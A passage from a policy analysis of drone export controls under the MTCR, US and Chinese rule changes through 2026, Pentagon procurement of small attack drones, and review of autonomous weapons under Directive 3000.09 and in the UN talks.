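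The Western reading was therefore better, but the Security Council never ruled on it. Russia, which had bought the drones, could veto any decision, and it disputed the UN Secretariat's right to examine the wreckage. In September 2025, the Council's older sanctions on Iran came back into force over Russian and Chinese objections. They include a general ban on Iranian arms exports, which covers drones regardless of range and payload.

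### The exception for slow drones

The United States had meanwhile been trying to loosen the rules for its own drones. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, gave the official reasoning in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020). He argued that many modern drones meet the Category I definition but are not a plausible way to deliver a nuclear weapon. MTCR members had to refuse to sell them, while non-members sold them freely.

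In March 2018, the United States proposed treating drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II, except for cruise missiles. It later offered to lower the limit to 700 km/h and exclude stealthy designs. After more than two years and five meetings of technical experts, the members still had not agreed. The regime decides by consensus, and Ford blamed "foot-dragging by some", apparently including Russia.

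The United States then acted on its own. In *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*, Ortagus (2020) announced on 24 July 2020 that the country would treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones with top speeds below 800 km/h as Category II. Ford defended this as consistent with the guidelines. He argued that evidence can overcome their presumption of denial, just as it can overcome the presumption of innocence, and that other members had wrongly come to treat the presumption of denial as a ban.

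Ford was right that the guidelines allow exceptions, but only on "rare occasions", and a standing exception for a whole class of aircraft is hard to describe as rare. A presumption is also normally overcome case by case, as the presumption of innocence is in court. Ford replied that officials would still review every sale individually. They did, but under the looser rules for Category II.

The speed limit was the weaker part of the 2020 exception. Ford wrote that known cruise missiles fly faster than 800 km/h, but the Banderol, which Ukraine's intelligence service calls a cruise missile, flies slower. The exception also excluded cruise missiles by name, but this solves the problem only if officials can tell what counts as one. The American proposal to the MTCR defined "cruise missile", but Ford's paper does not give the definition.

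### From missile to fighter aircraft

President Biden kept the 2020 exception. On 3 January 2025 he issued a memorandum that gave officials more flexibility to approve Category I exports to certain partners with strong export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*. The memorandum covered military missiles and space launch vehicles as well as drones, but not factories, and it kept the presumption of denial. Defense Daily reported in *Biden Memo Offers More Flexibility for Launch Vehicles, UAS* that the memorandum is classified, so outsiders cannot check its conditions.

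The second Trump administration went further for drones on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review requests to export them much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) gave the F-16 as an example and described the change as a way to sidestep the MTCR. Officials now consider each sale under the general policy on conventional arms, which still takes proliferation into account. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the department also called the MTCR "an important component of U.S. national security policy".

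It is unclear whether the new policy covers one-way attack drones. National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025) reported that officials had not named the models that qualify, and that the effect on loitering munitions and "other missile-like systems" was not yet known. Tom Karako, who directs the Missile Defense Project at CSIS, described the policy's scope in two ways. His Marie Kondo paper for CSIS refers to "certain" unmanned systems and concludes that the policy apparently does not extend to missiles. At an event later that month, recorded in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), he said the government would "treat all UASes as aircraft".

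The reasoning behind the policy suggests that it should not cover one-way drones. Fighters are designed to return, and the United States had told Russia that American armed drones were not missiles because they were "two-way, reusable systems". A government that keeps to that test cannot easily call a Shahed-type drone an aircraft in order to sell it.

The answer would matter less than it seems to for most one-way drones. An American LUCAS probably carries about 18 kg, so it was never in Category I and did not face the strong presumption of denial that the new policy removes. The question will matter more if a manufacturer builds a one-way drone that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. An exporter would want to call it an aircraft, although it would resemble the weapon that the 1983 working group had in mind more than a Reaper does.

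### Sales and legislation through 2026

According to Reuters, the new policy immediately cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, which it had requested in spring 2025. Kuramitsu adds that the sale could be part of a $142 billion arms deal. The old rule had made such sales harder but had not prevented all of them. Dent and Rumley (2025) point out in *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* that the United States had already approved eight MQ-9Bs for Qatar in March 2025. It had also exported Category I drones to France, Italy, Germany and Britain.

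In February 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on an "America First Arms Transfer Strategy". Its rationale is that foreign sales strengthen the American defence industry by creating demand for its products, according to IGCC's *Implications of Trump's Arms Sales Strategy* (2026). A White House industrial strategy in August left open that the US might further loosen missile technology controls for close allies, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported.

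A bill before the U.S. Congress, H.R. 3068, would end the presumption of denial for Category I and II exports to NATO members, major non-NATO allies and other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The bill does not distinguish between drones and missiles, so it would not matter which category a one-way drone belongs to, at least for those buyers. A House committee advanced it in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Advances Bills to Boost Defense Exports AUKUS* (2025). The vote was 26–24, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 3068 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed the bill at the committee stage in June 2026.

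Other governments' reactions are harder to trace, because the MTCR's members mostly deal with disagreements in private. Ford said that many members had supported the speed proposal. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, complains that Washington has loosened the rules too little and that the MTCR is still a barrier to cooperation.

### Did the old rule help rival suppliers?

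Karako thinks American refusals to export armed drones did nothing to reduce demand for them. Buyers went elsewhere, which helped Turkey, South Korea and Israel build up their industries and opened the market to China. He thinks the refusals also made misuse harder to prevent, because China and some other sellers attach fewer conditions to their drones than the United States does. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktars rather than American drones, which he attributes to MTCR restrictions.

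The best evidence for his case comes from the Middle East. Dent and Rumley report that Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq, all American partners, have bought Chinese drones, and that several turned to outside suppliers after the United States repeatedly refused to sell to them. Some also arranged to manufacture drones with China, so a rule meant to limit the number of suppliers seems to have helped increase it.

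The Bayraktar TB2 is a poor example, however, because it is in Category II. An American drone of the same size would have faced no strong presumption of denial, so Category I does not explain why Ukraine had a Turkish one. Turkey is also an MTCR member. The TB2's success shows that a manufacturer can sell many armed drones without crossing the 500 kg line. When the 2020 exception came out, Rachel Stohl, an arms-trade expert at the Stimson Center, said that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones, to which Category I did not apply, and that the change would not win back markets (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*).

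Events after 2020 also suggest that the presumption was not the only obstacle. The Reaper is slower than 800 km/h, so it was eligible for Category II treatment from July 2020. If the presumption had been the main obstacle, the Gulf states should have been able to buy Reapers soon afterwards, but Saudi Arabia was still asking five years later. Karako accepts that little changed and blames State Department officials for adding delays and conditions when they wrote the detailed guidance.

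Reinterpreting the MTCR would not remove other obstacles to exports. American officials worried that adversaries would capture or copy the technology, which is why Washington had not sold or donated large drones to Ukraine. Members of Congress objected to Saudi and Emirati air strikes on civilians in Yemen. The old rule probably cost American companies sales of large drones, and China benefited. It explains much less of Turkey's success, and almost nothing about the spread of small one-way drones.

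### Does loosening drone rules weaken restraint on missiles?

The arms-control objection is that a voluntary regime depends on members accepting limits they dislike. If the United States reinterprets a rule because it is losing sales, other members can do the same for weapons that worry Washington more. Stohl said in 2020 that the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints". Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that looser controls on drones could legitimize looser controls on conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, because armies increasingly use those in ordinary operations too.

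American policy has moved in the direction he predicted. Biden's memorandum covered missiles, H.R. 3068 would also cover them, and the White House strategy of August 2026 leaves open the possibility of doing so. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* describes a bipartisan trend towards promoting exports of space-launch technology that the MTCR covers. Karako's argument also goes beyond drones, since he wants a presumption of approval for close allies that buy or build long-range missiles.

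But supporters of these proposals want allies to have more missiles because of China and Russia, and would probably want this even if the drone rules had never changed. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* argues that conventional missiles and drones could dissuade allies from building nuclear weapons, which would reverse the assumption behind the MTCR. These American proposals also do not show that another country has sold a missile because Washington reclassified a drone.

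American policy also had little to do with the largest recent spread of attack drones. Iran, which is not an MTCR member, supplied Russia with drones too small for Category I. As Karako says, Iran was hardly worrying about the regime's norms.

Karako himself credits the MTCR with slowing or reversing missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. He thinks it succeeded because Western countries controlled most of the technology, which they no longer do. That is a good reason to expect less from the regime now, but it could still have some effect, particularly on heavy missiles that few countries can build.

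The objection is most convincing about definitions. If one member can decide on its own that a large drone is an aircraft, Russia can decide the same about a long-range attack drone. The United States could answer that a Reaper, unlike a Geran, returns from its mission, but only if it applies that distinction to its own exports. If it leaves the status of one-way drones unclear, it can sell them more freely but has a weaker basis for objecting when other countries do.

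### China's endurance test

China is not an MTCR member, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. Press and expert reports name it as an exporter of Category I drones. On 18 November 2026, it brought in new export rules for drones and parts with both civilian and military uses. The commerce ministry, the customs administration and the military's equipment department issued the rules jointly, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The stated aims include national security and non-proliferation.

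*China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that exporters need a licence for a drone that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least three hours. A simpler certificate for each shipment is enough if the drone can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and can take off and stay stable in gusts of 25 knots. The rules also cover self-navigating drones that can spray more than 80 litres, which could be used in a chemical attack, and radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. The reported thresholds do not include a 500 kg payload or a 300 km range.

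Endurance is only a rough substitute for range. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 300 km in three hours, so for slow aircraft the Chinese limit is close to the MTCR's. A drone with a Shahed's speed and range would stay up for almost 11 hours and need a licence. One that flew 1,000 km at 600 km/h, like a Geran-5, would stay up for only 100 minutes and could qualify for the simpler certificate, even though it is faster and harder to stop.

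The United States adopted the same three-hour limit for civil and dual-use drones three months earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), began easing export controls on these drones in January. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that the final rule, which took effect on 13 August, raised the endurance limit from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the test for gusts. But the rule kept stricter controls on any drone that can fly 300 km, whatever its payload, so a fast drone with a short endurance would still be covered.

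China's rules make up for some of this by controlling parts. They cover turbojets with at least 400 newtons of thrust and aircraft engines with more than 16 kW of continuous power, if they are specially designed for drones. The K2's 100 hp engine produces about 75 kW, well over the limit. Controls on engines and autopilots can affect a country that assembles one-way drones at home and never imports a complete aircraft. They are easier to evade, because a part made for something else, such as a motorcycle or light aircraft engine, is not specially designed for drones.

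## How the Pentagon buys small drones and reviews autonomous weapons

On 10 July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered U.S. forces to treat small drones more like ammunition, two months before the State Department began to review exports of large armed drones like sales of fighter aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), the memorandum containing his order, says small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and should be cheap, quick to replace and "categorized as consumable". This changes how units buy drones and what happens when they lose one. A separate order, Directive 3000.09, governs weapons whose software chooses targets.

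### What the memorandum changed

The consumable label covers Groups 1 and 2, drones weighing up to 55 pounds at take-off. The armed services previously counted them as durable property, which stays on a unit's books until someone accounts for its loss. A consumable, such as a battery, leaves the books when the unit uses it up.

Griffiths and Ivas (2025), both US Special Forces officers, write in *The Case for Treating Drones as Ammunition* that losing a drone used to trigger an investigation, even if the unit had expected to lose it. A unit that fires a Javelin anti-tank missile, which costs about $200,000, only has to record the shot.

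Investigating soldiers for losing a drone affects their behavior much as a loss penalty affects software. If the investigation is unpleasant enough, they will avoid risky training flights or leave the drone in its case. Ending these investigations should make training more realistic, but it also removes one reason to take care of a reusable drone.

Griffiths and Ivas want the Army to go further than the memorandum and put small drones into its ammunition supply system. Each unit would get a yearly allocation, forecast its needs, draw drones from stock and return any it had not used. The unit would own the controller, as it does the Javelin's launcher. They argue that allocations would cap spending and give manufacturers steadier orders. They have not tested the idea at scale and propose starting with a few brigades already experienced with drones.

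The memorandum also moved purchasing authority down to colonels and Navy captains, who can now buy small drones that comply with the law, including prototypes and designs their own troops have made. Large purchases need approval from the first general, admiral or civilian equivalent above them. Hegseth exempted small drones from most airworthiness requirements and gave review boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm the drones.

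The Pentagon classes drones as consumables by weight, so the label covers both a reusable quadcopter that scouts every day and a drone that flies once and explodes. It probably does not cover LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed and the one-way drone that most resembles a cruise missile, because the warhead alone weighs about 40 pounds.

### The Drone Dominance Program

The Pentagon is buying most of its small attack drones through the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, posts quantities and fixed prices in advance so that companies know what they could sell. Each of the program's four main phases includes a contest, called a Gauntlet, in which military operators fly the competing drones and the best performers win orders.

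According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 drones at $5,000 each in the first phase, rising to 150,000 at $2,300 each in the last. The total would be about 340,000 drones over two years. Harper (2026), in the later *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, gives the goal as more than 200,000 by 2027.

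The drones seem to be improving quickly. Harper reports that only 24% of those in the first Gauntlet reached 10 km. In the second, held in Colorado in the summer of 2026, all 11 models that the operators tested at long distance reached 15 km. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is for individual drones and the second is for models. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet.

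Deliveries have fallen behind schedule. By 25 August 2026, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones listed on the programme's order tracker, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. (Harper puts the first order at about 30,000.) The contest had ended in March, and the companies were supposed to deliver everything within four and a half months, but only three of the 11 had done so. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts, since American law keeps the military from using the cheap Chinese components that Ukraine and Russia rely on.

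This shortage undermines the idea that small drones are consumable. A unit that loses a $5,000 drone and waits two months for a replacement loses both the $5,000 and whatever the drone could have done in that time. Units that are short of one-way drones should save them for better targets, and units with reusable ones should be more careful to bring them back.

In July 2026, the Pentagon also expanded the programme beyond one-way drones by asking companies for small bombers that drop their weapons and return, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adds ‘bombers’ to Drone Dominance Program* (2026). It planned to buy up to 1,200 after a contest in October. One-way drones remain the priority. The request for the third phase, which closed on 13 October, was again for one-way attack drones, according to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*.

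### Central management in 2026

Hegseth's memorandum gave colonels more freedom and required each service to set up its own drone office. The offices were to compete to find the best way to buy drones. A year later, the Pentagon put a single manager over all of them.

That manager reports to the deputy secretary and oversees every uncrewed programme and its funding, according to the 1 July 2026 announcement reprinted by Seapower Magazine as *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) presents the change as a loss of power for the services. The announcement does not mention the colonels' authority to buy, so the two arrangements may coexist, with units buying small lots and the central office controlling the large programmes.

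On 30 September, Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. Creating the command requires a law, but the officials wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass one.

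The manager's office and the planned command both treat drones as a single category because drones have no crew, whether or not they are meant to return. Their officials will still have to decide how many reusable and how many one-way drones to buy.

### One-way drones and bombers in Ukraine

Ukrainian troops use both kinds heavily. Their one-way drones are small racing drones, also called first-person-view (FPV) drones. Their heavy bombers, nicknamed "Baba Yaga", usually fly at night, drop several munitions and return. The Ukrainian figures below and the Pentagon's requirements for its bomber come from Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New ‘Gauntlet’ Mission C Competition*. The last column divides price by number of flights.

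| Drone | Price | Flights before loss | Aircraft cost per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV | $400–1,000 | 1 | $400–1,000 |
| Ukrainian heavy bomber | $10,000–30,000 | 30–70 | $143–1,000 |
| Pentagon one-way drone | $5,000, falling to $2,300 | 1 | $2,300–5,000 |
| Pentagon bomber (required) | Up to $20,000 | At least 30, preferably 150 | $133–667 |

A bomber costs at least ten times as much as an FPV, but it can be cheaper per flight and can attack more than once on each flight. Suppose a $20,000 bomber lasts 50 flights and drops two bombs on each. The aircraft then costs $200 per bomb, compared with $700 for a mid-priced FPV. The bomber is cheaper per hit as long as its bombs hit at least 29% as often as FPVs do.

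That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the bomber costs $30,000 and lasts 30 flights, and the FPV costs only $400, the bombs have to hit 25% more often than the FPVs. With the most favourable figures for the bomber, the bombs need to hit only 7% as often. None of these calculations includes the cost of bombs, batteries or crews.

Inside Unmanned Systems reports that bombers compare well with FPVs in cost per strike, but it gives no hit rates for either, so the claim is plausible but unproven. Even reliable hit rates would be hard to compare, because the two types of drone attack different targets. FPVs can chase a moving vehicle or fly through a window, while bombers are better at dropping a heavy munition straight down into a trench or an open hatch.

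The other figures are uncertain too. The estimate of 30 to 70 flights comes from Ukrainian operators, and survival probably varies with the strength of local defences. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that experts attribute 40–50% of Russian casualties to FPVs and 20–30% to heavy bombers. But comparing the efficiency of the two drones also requires knowing how many of each Ukraine flew and lost.

The case for bombers looks stronger at American prices. A bomber that survived only the required minimum of 30 flights would cost $667 per flight, less than a third of the lowest planned price for a one-way drone. The preferred figure of 150 flights may be optimistic, since Ukraine loses one bomber in every 30 to 70 flights.

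Evidence from Ukraine supports treating FPV drones as consumables, because troops expect to lose one in every attack and can afford to. It gives much less support to treating bomber drones that way. A unit that loses a bomber on its second flight has wasted most of the drone's price, and its commander should find out why it was lost.

### One label for several jobs

Under the Pentagon's weight limit, some bombers are consumables and others are not, even though both kinds might fly 100 missions. DefenseScoop reports that officials expect most designs to weigh 55 pounds or less before loading, and that each must carry at least 8 kg, or about 18 pounds. A 35-pound bomber with that load takes off at 53 pounds, so it is a consumable. A 55-pound bomber with the same load takes off at 73 pounds, which puts it in Group 3, outside the rule.

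A single stock label also works badly when the same airframe can scout, drop a bomb or ram a target. A unit that plans 100 flights a month needs 100 drones if every flight is a one-way attack, but only two if the drones bomb and return, and each lasts 50 flights on average. A supply officer who knows only that the unit flies "consumable drones" could order far too many or far too few.

Griffiths and Ivas offer a partial answer, which is to give drones separate supply codes by role, with one for reconnaissance quadcopters and another for first-person-view drones. This works if soldiers use each drone in the role for which the depot issued it. But Hegseth's memorandum encourages troops to swap payloads and software at the front, so a drone issued for reconnaissance could become a munition the same day. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*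 that the Pentagon has also run a separate contest for warheads that can fit any drone design.

Reusable drones also wear out with use, unlike ammunition. A rifle round that a unit draws and hands back is normally as good as before, but a drone that comes back after 40 flights may need new motors, and the next unit to draw it has to know that.

The consumable label is simple, though, and for a $1,000 drone the paperwork it avoids could easily cost more than the losses that paperwork would prevent. The Army could keep the label and still record each drone's flights, payload and cause of loss, without investigating. Planners would then know how quickly units use up drones in each role.

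Developers should not use the supply code to set the loss penalty in a drone's software, because two drones coded as consumable can differ widely in the value of their remaining flights. If a bomber would otherwise last another 50 flights with two bombs each, ramming a truck with it gives up 100 later attacks. Ramming the truck with a drone that is on its last usable battery and has no way home gives up almost nothing.

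### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who selects the target. The current version, issued in January 2023, still set the review process in July 2026, when Congress was considering whether to write it into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. If software selects the target while a person watches and can abort the attack, the weapon is still autonomous, though "operator-supervised".

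Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

None of this depends on whether the weapon returns. The table applies the directive's distinction to several drones. The foreign ones are included only as illustrations.

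| | A person selects the target | Software selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Expendable | FPV drone; basic Shahed with preset coordinates | Harpy |
| Reusable | MQ-9 Reaper | A bomber that chooses where to drop its bombs |

Only weapons in the right-hand column would normally need the senior review. A colonel can therefore buy a $1,000 drone as a consumable but need approval from senior Pentagon officials before using software that lets the drone choose whom to attack. A reusable aircraft costing millions may not need that approval if a person selects every target.

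The Pentagon's planned small bombers show how easily a drone could change from semi-autonomous to autonomous. The request to industry lists automatic target recognition as a desirable feature. The bomber is semi-autonomous if a soldier picks the target, whether the software marks possible targets for the soldier or only keeps the drone pointed at the chosen vehicle. If the software picks the vehicle and releases the bomb, the bomber is autonomous, even though its airframe and stock label are the same.

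Hegseth's memorandum makes such changes easier. It calls for software updates within hours and nightly retraining of the models that drones use. It does not mention Directive 3000.09, and it lets colonels test autonomous small drones only if they are non-lethal, so it does not appear to relax the review for armed ones. But a unit could add a feature to its drones without noticing that it has created an autonomous weapon. A review before fielding gives little protection if the drone's software changes after officials approve it.

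Critics also find the directive vague. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would make the requirement more specific. These weapons would have to let people intervene or end an attack, let them take manual control if something fails, and record how targets were selected. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

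The record-keeping rule would be harder for expendable weapons to meet. A reusable bomber can return with its records, but a one-way drone destroys its memory when it hits the target, so it would have to transmit the data first, and jamming could prevent that. A database of failures would therefore tend to contain better evidence about reusable drones, unless officials made a special effort to investigate failures of one-way drones.

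The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. A cut that large could leave the office with too few people to apply the new testing rules.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023, their group of experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target these weapons can engage and the duration, area and scale of their operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed similar limits in 2021. It also wanted people to be able to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time, which would amount to an abort function.

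These proposals address time limits, and the Red Cross also addresses aborting, but none of them distinguish reusable weapons from expendable ones. The group was due to report to a treaty conference in November 2026, and its later drafts may be more detailed.

Whether a drone can be reused could matter for a limit on how long it may search. A Harpy's search ends when it attacks or runs out of fuel, so a limit per launch covers its only flight. A reusable drone could land, change its battery and resume the same search, and negotiators would have to decide whether the time limit starts again.
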